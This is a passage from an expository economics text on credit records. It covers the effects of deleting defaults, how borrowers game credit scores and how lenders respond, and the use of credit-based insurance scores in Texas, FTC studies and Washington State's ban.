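These results give little support to the missing-data loop. If lenders had been wrongly pessimistic about former bankrupts, these borrowers should have repaid as well as others with similar scores once lenders could no longer single them out, but they fell behind more often. Dobbie and colleagues found that 19.3% of people who had never filed for bankruptcy fell behind on a credit card within three years. The rate was 5.2 percentage points higher for people with a recently removed bankruptcy, after accounting for earlier scores. For mortgages, the rate was 11.7% among people who had never filed and 11.1 points higher among those with a recently removed bankruptcy. Lenders' caution about this group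 was justified on average. The loop could still be strong for groups with few records, because lenders have never tested their beliefs about them.

The price loop also looks weak here. If bad terms had caused much of these borrowers' risk, better treatment should have made them safer and the gain in their scores should have grown, but it shrank by three-quarters in three years. Dobbie and colleagues found neither the longer-term damage that Musto reported nor a lasting improvement in scores. The test is imperfect because the borrowers also took on more debt, and the data did not include their interest rates. It also covers only people who went bankrupt at least seven years earlier, and high prices may do most of their damage in the first years after a default.

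### Jobs in Sweden and the United States

The clearest evidence for the spillover loop comes from Sweden. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) used a policy change in how long records of missed payments stayed on file to study people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. One more year with a negative record reduced their employment by 3 percentage points and their wages by about $1,000. Some became self-employed instead. Their credit fell by only a quarter as much as their wages. The loop is complete if lower wages then lead to new missed payments, which is plausible for people who had already failed to repay a pawnbroker.

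The American study found that removing a bankruptcy from a person's credit report had almost no effect on work. Dobbie and colleagues could rule out gains of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings three years later. The result held for minority workers and in the weak job market after 2008. State bans on employer credit checks also had little effect on people who had been bankrupt. Some estimates suggested modest gains for people without a job and in the finance industry, but they varied too much with the statistical method to be reliable.

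One explanation is that a bad record is far more unusual in Sweden, so a Swedish employer may read more into a missed payment. Dobbie and colleagues cite surveys from 2007 and 2008 in which fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and a similar share were behind on other loans, while about 21% of American households were behind on some debt. American employers would also learn little from an old bankruptcy. Three years after being hired, workers who had once been bankrupt were almost exactly as likely as other workers to have a job, and the share still with the same employer differed by less than 1 percentage point.

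The age of the records may also matter. Most negative records in Sweden lasted only three years, while the American bankruptcies were seven years old. Dobbie and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to newer records or other types of records, so the spillover loop could be larger soon after a default.

Bankruptcy helped people more than removing the record of it did. Dobbie and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chapter 13 protection, which cancels debts and stops creditors from seizing wages, raised employment by 6.8 percentage points and earnings by 25% over five years. This suggests that the debts were a much bigger obstacle to work than the record.

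### Who pays for deletion

These studies mostly follow the people whose records disappeared. Lenders also treat people with clean records differently, because they can no longer tell the two groups apart. Suppose 100 people have a bad record and 80% of them would repay, while 300 have a clean record and 96% would repay. A lender that loses 90 on each default must earn 22.5 on each repaid loan to break even on the first group, but only 3.8 on the second. If the bad records are deleted, the lender sees a single group of 400, of whom 92% will repay. It must then earn 7.8 on each repaid loan, so people with clean records pay about twice as much as before.

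At a 92% repayment rate, the lender in the example can still lend to everyone. If there were 200 people in each group, the overall repayment rate would be 88%. A lender that could earn only 10 on a repaid loan would then refuse all 400, including those with clean records.

In February 2012, a new Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in overdue debts. Bureaus still reported new defaults. The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults, and the press presented it as relief after the 2010 earthquake. Banks could still see old defaults at other banks through the regulator, but not those at department stores, which lend to more Chileans than banks do.

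*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) uses records of all Chilean bank borrowers, about 5.6 million people. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's defaults, once with the records that a law deleted and once without them. The difference between the two predictions shows how much riskier or safer the person would look to a bank after the deletion. The researchers then compared borrowing before and after the law.

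| Change in predicted default after deletion | Share of borrowers | Change in new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 15% | 16% | +11.8% |
| Changed by less than 15% | 32% | Comparison group |
| Rose by at least 15% | 53% | −6.4% |

Losers outnumbered winners by more than three to one, and total borrowing in these two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The calculation assumes that the deletion did not affect the comparison group. To check this, the researchers compared defaulters in that group who owed just above the 2.5 million peso limit with those who owed just below it, and found no difference in borrowing.

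Prices rose, as in the example. The median interest rate on small consumer loans was 26% before the deletion, rose by 5.3 percentage points after it, and reached almost 35% within a year. Rates on large loans did not change, so a general rise in interest rates is an unlikely cause. Most new borrowers had no defaults, so people who had paid on time probably bore much of the increase.

Borrowing fell by a larger percentage among poorer people. The people who lost the most resembled those who gained in most respects, except that they had not defaulted. In the Chicago Booth article *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman, one of the researchers, concludes that, in general, limits on information often hurt the kind of people they are meant to help.

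That lesson fits Chile better than it fits ordinary expiry. The Chilean law hid defaults that were still unpaid, the kind lenders have most reason to care about, for a fifth of all adults at once. Many of the people who benefited soon defaulted on something else, and within three years the number of people with reported defaults had nearly returned to its old level.

A smaller deletion in the United States had smaller effects in the same direction. In July 2017 the credit bureaus removed tax liens and other public records, except bankruptcies, from credit files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020) reports that after a year, people who had lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debts both rose by 6%. Among people who had never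 had such a record, credit shifted from groups in which the records had been common to groups in which they had been rare. A clean file had been more valuable in the groups where records were common, because it distinguished a person from the many others with records.

### How long to keep a record

By 2007, more than 90% of countries with credit bureaus had rules that erased defaults after a fixed time. Dobbie and colleagues noted in 2019 that most negative records lasted three years in Sweden, six in the United Kingdom and Canada, and seven in the United States.

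The strongest argument for expiry is that it works like insurance. Musto cites research that links bankruptcy to medical bills, and other filers have lost a job or gone through a divorce. Nobody can buy insurance against a ruined credit record, but expiry provides a crude form of it. Everyone pays slightly more for credit so that people who have had a disaster can eventually borrow again. Liberman and colleagues accept that deletion may have this benefit, and treat their findings as an estimate of its cost. In their main model, the Chilean law increased by 66% the losses that occur because lenders can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

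The insurance is badly targeted, because poorer people with clean records pay more of the premium than richer people with clean records. A short expiry period makes this worse by hiding newer defaults, which are generally better predictors of future default. A long period leaves people exposed to the feedback loops in the years when the Swedish evidence suggests the loops do the most harm. The American results don't identify an ideal period, but they show that a bankruptcy still matters to lenders after seven years.

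The expiry rule also applies only to companies that supply credit reports. Musto notes that a card issuer could apparently refuse someone because of a 12-year-old bankruptcy if the person had defaulted on one of its own cards. A large lender with decades of customer records can therefore use old information that a smaller competitor can't look up.

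## Raising the score without changing the risk

Someone with a bad credit record can wait for it to expire or try to raise their score sooner. Some ways of raising a score make the person a safer borrower, while others leave their risk unchanged. Credit bureaus cite manipulation as a reason to keep their formulas secret, so evidence on manipulation bears on how much applicants may learn about their scores.

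### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means raising one's score without changing the thing the score is meant to predict. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from schools. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school could choose pupils by the number of books at home. If parents found out, they could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would stop predicting much. Gaming differs from fraud in that these parents break no rule.

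A borrower who sets up automatic payments and stops paying late has a better score and is also a better risk. The borrowers who paid on time more often after Sallie Mae emailed them improved in both ways. A borrower who pays off a card the day before the bank reports the balance, and runs it up again the day after, owes as much as before and has gamed the score without becoming a better risk.

Many actions are harder to classify. Someone who pays off a card with a loan from a relative has less recorded debt but still owes the money. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that people who are already creditworthy also game their scores, routinely opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain time. A lender that sees only the records often can't tell whether the risk has changed.

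### Buying points

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a contest between a lender and an applicant. The lender publishes a rule, and the applicant then decides whether to change their data, at a cost both know. The lender wants its decisions to fit applicants' original data, while applicants want approval if it is worth more to them than the cost of the change.

The lender in the scorecard example breaks even at 565 points. Suppose that a loan is worth 100 to an applicant and that each extra point costs the applicant 5. Applicants will raise their score by up to 20 points to get a loan, so anyone who starts at 545 or more can get one. (Someone who starts at exactly 545 gains nothing on balance, but the example assumes that they still raise their score.) On the earlier scale, people who start at 545 repay about 82% of the time, and the lender loses an average of about 8 on each loan to them.

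The lender can respond by raising the cutoff to 585. Only people who started with at least 565 points can now afford to reach it, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. But creditworthy applicants with 565 to 584 points, who used to qualify for free, must now pay to raise their scores. Someone with 565 points has to spend 100, the whole value of the loan.

Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a lending rule as the least that a person who would repay must spend to be accepted, averaged over all such people. They prove that any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cutoff when applicants game it also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that applicants must always spend something to look like a better risk, and more for a larger improvement. The cutoff that is best for the lender also imposes the largest burden of any cutoff a sensible lender would consider.

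The lender could choose a cutoff in between, such as 575. It would then accept people who started with 555 or more, and its average loss on a loan to any of them would be at most about 4. The most a creditworthy applicant would have to pay would fall from 100 to 50. A lender has no reason to make this trade unless its customers can go elsewhere or a regulator requires it.

The answer of 585 also assumes one score and a single known price per point. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends only on where the person starts and ends, in a simple form they call separable. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient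 method can find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same. A lender with hundreds of inputs may therefore have no reliable way to calculate the right defense.

### When points cost some people more

A person with savings can clear a card balance in an afternoon, while someone without savings may need months. Suppose that members of a poorer group pay 20 for each point, so they can raise their scores by only 5 points. The table shows the results for applicants from the two groups.

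| Original score | Cutoff 565, 5 a point | Cutoff 565, 20 a point | Cutoff 585, 5 a point | Cutoff 585, 20 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | Approved, pays 75 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 562 | Approved, pays 15 | Approved, pays 60 | Refused | Refused |
| 570 | Approved | Approved | Approved, pays 75 | **Refused** |
| 582 | Approved | Approved | Approved, pays 15 | Approved, pays 60 |
| 590 | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |

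At a cutoff of 585, the lender refuses everyone in the poorer group who started with 565 to 579 points, although it would make money on nearly all of them. If each group has one creditworthy applicant at every score from 565 to 604, the social burden, which is the average cost to these applicants of reaching 585, is about 26 in the better-off group and 105 in the poorer one.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) that the lender can't solve this by choosing a different cutoff. A cutoff of 570 would be exactly right for the poorer group, and 585 for the better-off group. At 577, the lender accepts better-off people who started with as little as 557 and refuses poorer people who started with 565 to 571. Any cutoff between 570 and 585 wrongly admits some better-off applicants, wrongly refuses some poorer ones, or both. The proof assumes that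 the lender must use one rule for everyone, which is realistic because lenders usually can't see who finds it harder to raise their score and often aren't allowed to treat groups differently.

Hu and colleagues also found that paying part of the poorer group's costs can backfire. Suppose that most applicants are poor and the lender has therefore set its cutoff at 570. A public program now covers three-quarters of the poorer group's costs, so both groups pay 5 a point. (In the researchers' own model, the lender pays the subsidy.) The lender can then raise the cutoff to 585 without losing any creditworthy customers. A poorer applicant with 575 points used to qualify for free and must now pay 50. Nobody in the poorer group gains, because everyone in it whom the lender now accepts could already get a loan for the same cost or less. Better-off applicants with 550 to 564 points lose their loans,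 and only the lender gains.

Milli and colleagues applied their model to 2003 credit scores collected by the Federal Reserve Board. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff would force more of them to raise their scores to qualify. The racial gap in social burden grew as the cutoff rose, however hard the researchers assumed it was to gain a point. They did not observe anyone raising a score, however, and they concede that real people are unlikely to respond as precisely as the model requires.

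### An experiment with phone data in Nairobi

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured how people respond to a scoring rule when real money depends on it. The setting resembled the loan apps common in Kenya, where an estimated 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan in 2018. These apps track how people use their phones and turn the data into a credit score. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people according to other characteristics that phone use can predict, such as income or performance on an intelligence test.

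They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about phone use, and the experiment went through three stages:

1. In some weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones. These weeks showed their normal behavior.
2. In other weeks, the app rewarded one behavior chosen at random, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behavior was to change.
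3. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the person was, say, a high earner. Some participants learned only the goal, while others saw the exact rule and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and simple behaviors were easier to change than complex ones. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to rewards as the number of people called during working hours. A table in the August 2026 online appendix lists costs for more than 60 behaviors, from a fraction of a cent for sending a text to huge sums for changing the average length of a call by one second.

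The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by x units costs a person ½cx², so each further unit costs more than the last. A person rewarded b per unit therefore gains most by changing the behavior by b/c units. The standard rule for guessing income deducted about 0.4 cents for every text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. The estimated c for texts was 0.035, so a typical person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The same rule paid about 0.6 cents for every outgoing call, but the estimated c for calls was 0.48, so the person would make only about one extra call, and neither change would affect their income.

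If everyone gamed the rule to the same extent, a lender could subtract the effect, as the cutoff of 585 does. The damage comes from differences in how easily people can change their behavior. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th percentile, and people who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier than others.

Björkegren and colleagues therefore built a second rule that predicts how people will respond and gives less weight to behaviors that some can easily fake. For income, it cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.4 cents to 0.1 and ignored incoming texts, but it kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. The table gives the typical error, the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them.

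| Rule | Participants knew only the goal | Participants saw the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to withstand gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. When the researchers disclosed the gaming-resistant rule, its error was only 9.3% larger than the secret standard rule's. These estimates have wide margins of error and changed between drafts. The corresponding figures were 23% and about 8% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). In every draft, anticipating gaming removes most of the accuracy loss from disclosure.

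The experiment is a limited guide to lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income and intelligence among participants, so the rules were weak. Participants also had nothing to repay. The rules they saw had at most three inputs, and the researchers rounded their values to whole numbers because people in focus groups struggled with decimals. Few people could use the full formula of a model with hundreds of inputs in the same way.

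Lenders more often respond to gaming by retraining the model on new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with a case they chose to show how it can fail. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next round raised it back to about 4,200. The rule kept alternating between relying on an easily faked behavior and almost ignoring it, an extreme example of the failure to settle that *Performative Prediction* describes. The rule that anticipated gaming had an error of about 7.

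### Borrowed credit histories

American borrowers can raise their scores with somebody else's credit history. A cardholder can add another person as an authorized user, who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's history can then appear in that person's credit file. Parents often add their children this way to help them start a credit record. In a practice called piggybacking, strangers pay to be added. Brokers pay people with strong accounts to add a customer for a billing cycle or two, and the customer never receives the card, according to *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry on the website of the identity-checking company Microblink.

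A rule against discrimination makes it hard for lenders to ignore these accounts. Regulation B requires credit histories to include accounts on which a person's spouse made them an authorized user, as Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?* Without this rule, a wife who had always used her husband's account could have no credit history. Card issuers generally report all authorized users without indicating which are spouses. A scoring model therefore can't distinguish a wife from a stranger who paid to be added, and Avery and colleagues conclude that it effectively has to treat them alike.

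The payment history of a couple's shared card is evidence about both of them, because they usually live on the same money, whereas a stranger's card shows only that the customer could afford the broker's fee. In a later version of the study, Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013) warn that piggybacking may help people get credit they would not otherwise qualify for. It probably changes thin files most, since they contain few other records. But piggybacking is hard to condemn altogether, because Blattner and Nelson found that thin files lead lenders to refuse many creditworthy people, and some piggybackers may be among them.

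Microblink reports that many scoring models now give authorized-user accounts less weight, especially if the user shares no surname or address with the cardholder. Names and addresses are easy to check and suggest whether two people are family, but they can misclassify an unmarried partner or a wife who kept her name and lives apart. Microblink adds that the models discount these accounts only partly and inconsistently, and that fraudsters use piggybacking to quickly give invented people a credit history.

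### Lenders and the 620 cutoff

Lenders have also focused on a credit score and neglected the risk it was meant to measure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders sold their mortgages to investors, who relied on a few recorded facts about each loan. One rule of thumb among investors was to favor borrowers with a FICO score of at least 620, so a loan at 621 was easier to sell than one at 619.

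A borrower with a credit score of 621 should be about as safe as one with 619. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, published in 2010 by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, compared subprime mortgages on either side of 620. Among loans that lenders had sold to investors, those just above 620 defaulted around 10% to 25% more often than those just below it. The paper concludes that lenders were less careful with loans they expected to sell, and stopped checking things investors could not see, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. The effect appeared only where such information mattered.

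Bubb and Kaufman later disputed this reading, arguing that lenders used 620 as a cutoff for deciding how closely to examine applicants, which would produce a jump in defaults even if the lenders kept the loans. On either account, loans just above 620 defaulted more often than loans just below it because lenders examined the higher-scoring applicants less closely.

Rajan, Seru and Vig studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly based interest rates on the facts they reported to investors and ignored the rest. Later borrowers were therefore riskier than earlier ones with the same reported facts, even if none of them gamed anything. A default model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults in the later ones, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported facts mattered most.

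### Drivers under observation

Scoring can also improve behavior. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman studied a large American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount on later premiums if they let it track their driving for a limited time. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up became about 30% safer while the insurer tracked them.

Tracking worked because the easiest way to look like a safe driver is to drive safely. Drivers who brake more gently to please the insurer also have fewer crashes. A driver could still cheat by having a careful relative drive, but that is harder than sending fewer texts. The 30% figure describes volunteers during the weeks when their driving counted toward a discount, so it doesn't show that they stayed safer afterward or that reluctant drivers would respond as well.

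A scoring company could try to use only inputs that cause the outcome, so that any attempt to raise the score would also reduce the risk. Björkegren and colleagues point out that such a rule can encourage useful effort, as an exam encourages students to study, but may predict less well because it discards other informative inputs. People also have to be able to make the effort. A night-shift nurse who loses points for driving after midnight can't raise the score without changing jobs. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) examines the conflict between encouraging useful effort fairly and making the most accurate decisions.

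### Checking instead of raising the cutoff

A lender can also audit applicants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as a tool that research on gaming has neglected. In the example, suppose the lender keeps its cutoff at 565 but investigates half of the applicants whose scores have recently risen, and refuses those it catches gaming. Buying points now gives an applicant only a 50% chance of a loan worth 100, so nobody will buy more than 10 points. The lender still accepts some people it would rather refuse, but creditworthy applicants with 565 points or more pay nothing.

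A fine would deter more people than a refusal, but it works better against lies than against gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. An official can check for a television and penalize a false answer. Someone who added a relative's card to their file has broken no rule, and a lender that punished them would need a way to tell that they had not actually become a better risk. People in some Chinese cities have bought and sold awards that earn points, and an award can be genuine even if its holder did little to deserve it.

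### When to keep the formula secret

Secrecy does slow gaming. When participants in Nairobi knew only the goal, 38.5% of the measured changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they saw the rule. Disclosure can also be expensive when large sums depend on the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could join a public program. The resulting manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

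Hardt and colleagues nevertheless consider secrecy a fragile defense, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In one case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day. Ordinary applicants lack the time and money that such people can spend investigating a secret formula, and may turn to brokers and websites that promise to "hack your credit score", a phrase that Björkegren and colleagues found on more than 50,000 sites.

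Disclosure matters for the comparison between groups because part of the price of a point is the cost of finding out what counts. If poorer applicants pay 20 a point partly because they lack this information, disclosure would lower that price, and a cutoff of 585 would shut out fewer of them. The gain isn't certain, because a lender that had kept its cutoff low for their sake might now raise it, as with the subsidy.

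The case for secrecy depends mostly on the input. If a lender announces that it counts late payments, people can improve their scores on that input only by paying on time. If the German furniture shop studied by Berg and colleagues had announced that customers with a T-Online address rarely default, anyone could have opened a T-Online account, and the address would have stopped predicting default. But secrecy would protect this input only until customers found out, and the shop would also find it the hardest input to defend to a customer it had refused. Secrecy is easier to justify for detecting fraud. A real applicant has a claim to know why the lender refused, but that doesn't entitle someone who invents a borrower to know which inconsistencies will give them away.

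American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, but they needn't explain how each factor counted. This leaves honest applicants guessing and protects the lender only slightly, because many refused people could pool their notices and work out much of the formula. A lender could disclose the direction and rough weight of each input that people can improve by becoming better risks, and withhold details that would help only people who want to fake the other inputs.

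A company that claims disclosure would ruin its score could also measure the damage. Using only the first two stages of the Nairobi experiment, the researchers' model predicted that the gaming-resistant rule, once disclosed, would have an error 9.8% larger than that of the secret standard rule. The actual difference was 9.3%. But the model greatly overestimated the error of the standard rule once disclosed, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. A company that relied on a similar forecast could sincerely overstate the danger. European authorities and courts, which already review companies' trade-secret claims about scoring, could ask for a small trial like the one in Nairobi before accepting that applicants should not see a formula.

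## Using credit records to price insurance and screen job applicants

Lenders use borrowing records to predict repayment. American insurers use the same records to predict claims, and some employers use them to judge job applicants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has allowed both uses since 1970, so they are a long-running test of what happens when companies use data from one setting to ration services in another.

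### How an insurance score differs from a credit score

A credit-based insurance score uses a person's credit record to predict how much an insurer will pay out on that person's claims, not whether the person will pay the premiums. According to the FTC's 2007 report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, FICO introduced the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. By 2007, the 15 largest car insurers all used such scores.

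Developers build an insurance score much as they build a credit score, but they use past insurance policies to find which items in customers' credit records went with higher claims. They often predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Suppose two groups of drivers each pay an average of $1,000 a year, and the insurer pays out $700 per driver in the first group and $500 in the second. The loss ratios are 70% and 50%. Premiums already reflect age, driving record and other factors, so the gap reflects differences in risk that those factors don't account for. If the first group has more late payments, a developer has a reason to include late payments in the score.

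To build its own insurance score, the FTC started with 180 items in credit records and kept 15. Six concerned delinquencies, such as late payments. Others included the number of accounts close to their limits, the age of credit card accounts and recent inquiries from lenders. Most of these items also go into ordinary credit scores, and *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of score as very highly correlated.

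Insurance scores differ from lending scores mainly in what they predict and how companies use them. Lenders often refuse people below a cutoff, while insurers mostly use the score to set a price. Some insurers use it to assign a customer to a risk pool with its own base price, and others use it to adjust the price afterward. Claims are rare even among drivers with low scores. The FTC counted 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars in the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers, so most drivers who pay more because of a low score make no collision claim that year.

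### The Texas study

The Texas legislature ordered the state's Department of Insurance to find out whether the scores worked. The department's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) found that people with worse scores had more claims. It also found that Black policyholders had scores 10% to 35% worse than white policyholders, depending on the insurer, and Hispanic policyholders 5% to 25% worse.

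The insurance commissioner, Jose Montemayor, suspected that the scores added little and stood in for something unlawful. In a second report, the Texas Department of Insurance (2005) therefore accounted for other factors, such as where people lived and their driving records. The report covered almost 2 million years of car insurance and more than 600,000 years of home insurance. The tenth of policyholders with the worst scores still typically had claims 1.5 to 2 times as high as the tenth with the best. For car liability insurance, the score was about as useful as driving record. It predicted how often people claimed, but there was little or no sign that it predicted the size of their claims.

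Montemayor concluded that Texas law gave the commissioner no power to ban the scores. The law forbade insurers to use race, but it allowed any other factor that actuarial evidence supported, even if it hurt some groups more than others. Montemayor left the decision to the legislature and advised it to phase in any ban, because a sudden one would raise many people's premiums at once.

### The FTC's test for a racial proxy

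The FTC's 2007 study used car insurance policies from July 2000 to June 2001. After accounting for other risk factors, insurers paid out 1.7 times as much on property damage claims for drivers in the lowest tenth of credit-based insurance scores as for drivers in the highest tenth. Black and Hispanic drivers had much lower scores. About 26% of Black drivers and 19% of Hispanic drivers fell in the lowest tenth, while 3% and 5% fell in the highest. Differences in age, sex and neighborhood income explained little of this gap.

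To measure how far the score worked as a proxy, the FTC compared a model that omitted race, ethnicity and neighborhood income with one that included them. Omitting them may give the score too much weight, because the score picks up differences in claims that are really associated with race. Including them removes that excess weight. The FTC then used the score's weight from each model to calculate how much the score changed each group's predicted claims.

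| Group | Median person's place among all scores | Change in predicted claims from using scores | Same change with race, ethnicity and income in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23rd percentile | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | 32nd percentile | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Asian | 52nd percentile | −4.9% | −4.8% |
| White | 54th percentile | −1.6% | −1.4% |

By this measure, the proxy effect accounts for 1.1 points of the 10-percentage-point increase for Black drivers (about a ninth) and a sixth of the increase for Hispanic drivers. Scores also predicted claims within each group, which they could not do if they only stood in for race.

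The proxy effect was largest for comprehensive insurance, which covers theft and vandalism. Adding the racial controls reduced the estimated cost of drivers in the lowest tenth of scores from 1.95 to 1.74 times that of drivers in the highest tenth. The FTC had no good measure of local theft risk, so race may have served as a proxy for neighborhood in this test.

In these results, the score is not mainly a proxy for race, but its use still raises the predicted cost of insuring Black drivers by about a tenth. Critics often combine these two issues. As with the Federal Reserve Board's similar test of credit scores, a small proxy effect does not show that the credit records are free of past discrimination.

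The FTC also looked for a score that would predict claims equally well with smaller gaps between groups. One attempt included race in the model while choosing the credit items, and another used only white customers' data. Both predicted claims about as well as the original score and left the gaps almost unchanged. After trying several approaches, the FTC concluded that no such model was readily available. Blattner and Nelson later had the same difficulty with credit scores.

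### Objections to the FTC's data

The data for the FTC's report on credit-based insurance scores came from five insurers that together had 27% of the market. They had already supplied the same records for a study commissioned by insurance trade associations. In a joint response, four consumer and civil rights groups compared this to studying the health effects of tobacco with data that tobacco companies had selected, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented from the report, according to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*.

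The FTC checked the insurers' figures against a separate database of claims from most major car insurers. The pattern was similar for the same year, though weaker for injury claims. In the following six months, the relationship between score and claims was much flatter for collision insurance, possibly because the scores were out of date. This check makes it less likely that the five insurers misreported their claims, but they may still have been unusual. The database also belonged to ChoicePoint, which sold the insurance score that the FTC was testing. The Texas study is better evidence on this point because a regulator ran it on a legislature's orders and reached a similar result.

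A second limitation is that the FTC did not observe how much the scores changed anyone's premium. It assumed that premiums would follow predicted claims and acknowledged that this assumption probably overstated the effect so far, because insurers often did not rescore existing customers.

Critics also objected that the FTC could not explain why the scores worked. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) warned that if insurers need no explanation, they could price by any characteristic, such as hair color. The FTC had considered that people who are careful with money may also drive carefully, that people in financial trouble may be distracted or readier to claim, and that people with low scores may drive more miles or spend less on repairs. It could test only the repair explanation. If poor maintenance were the main reason, the scores should have predicted much less for new cars, but people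 in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.68 times as much as those in the highest tenth for the newest cars and 1.81 times for the oldest.

### What homeowners pay

Blonz and colleagues observed premiums, which the FTC could not. They linked 70 million home insurance policies to mortgage records and to estimates of each property's risk from natural disasters. In 2024, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more than those in the highest fifth for the same coverage and deductible in the same state, a difference of about 24% of the average premium. From 2015 to 2024, being in the lowest rather than the highest fifth of credit scores raised premiums by about as much as being in the highest rather than the lowest fifth of disaster risk.

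The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that a low score adds $1,996 a year, or 99%, to the typical homeowner's premium, four times the estimate by Blonz and colleagues. The federation used price quotes, whereas Blonz and colleagues used policies that people had bought. Homeowners who get a high quote can choose an insurer that gives credit less weight, so the lower figure is a better guide to what people pay. Those who do not shop around may pay the higher one.

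The study also offers evidence on why credit predicts claims. An insurer's expected cost is the chance of damage, times the average cost of the damage, times the chance that the owner files a claim. Suppose two homes each have a 5% yearly chance of damage averaging $10,000. If one owner would file a claim 60% of the time and the other 75% of the time, the expected costs are $300 and $375. The second owner costs 25% more to insure, although the homes are equally safe.

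Blonz and colleagues found more frequent but smaller claims in ZIP codes with lower average credit scores. This fits the idea that people without savings claim for damage that richer owners would repair at their own expense. Poor maintenance seems to explain little, because the premium gap, as a share of the average premium, was nearly as large among homes less than 15 years old. The researchers had no claims data for individual policyholders, so they describe their evidence on causes as suggestive.

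### Washington State's attempted ban

In March 2021, Washington's insurance commissioner issued an emergency rule barring insurers from using credit records to price car, home and renters' insurance. The commissioner argued that the pandemic had made the records unreliable, partly because federal law let people postpone mortgage payments. The rule took effect in June. In October a court overturned it, finding no justification for using emergency powers.

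The commissioner adopted the ban again through the ordinary process in February 2022, but legal proceedings kept it from taking effect. In August 2022 a court ruled that the commissioner had exceeded the office's authority, and the commissioner did not appeal. As in Texas, the obstacle was the limits on the regulator's legal power rather than the evidence about the scores.

Blonz and colleagues compared the same homeowners' premiums before, during and after the ban. During the ban, annual premiums for the fifth of homeowners with the lowest credit scores fell by about $175 relative to those with middling scores, while premiums for the highest fifth rose by about $100. The ban removed about 70% of the premium gap between homeowners with low and high scores, but the gap had returned by September 2022. Insurers evidently could not quickly find other inputs to replace credit records. Homeowners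 did not noticeably change their coverage, and mortgage delinquencies did not change in response.

The ban was in effect for only about four months, so insurers had little time to look for substitutes. Results from longer bans are somewhat reassuring. In California, Maryland and Massachusetts, which prohibit credit-based pricing of home insurance, the gap between the lowest and highest fifths was about $170 a year, compared with $382 elsewhere. People with low scores may still pay more in those states because insurers can use their claims history.

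### Prediction and blame

Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, asked why American lawmakers kept challenging credit-based insurance scores even after most had accepted that the scores predicted claims. Kiviat analyzed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, mostly from hearings and regulators' meetings since the early 1990s.

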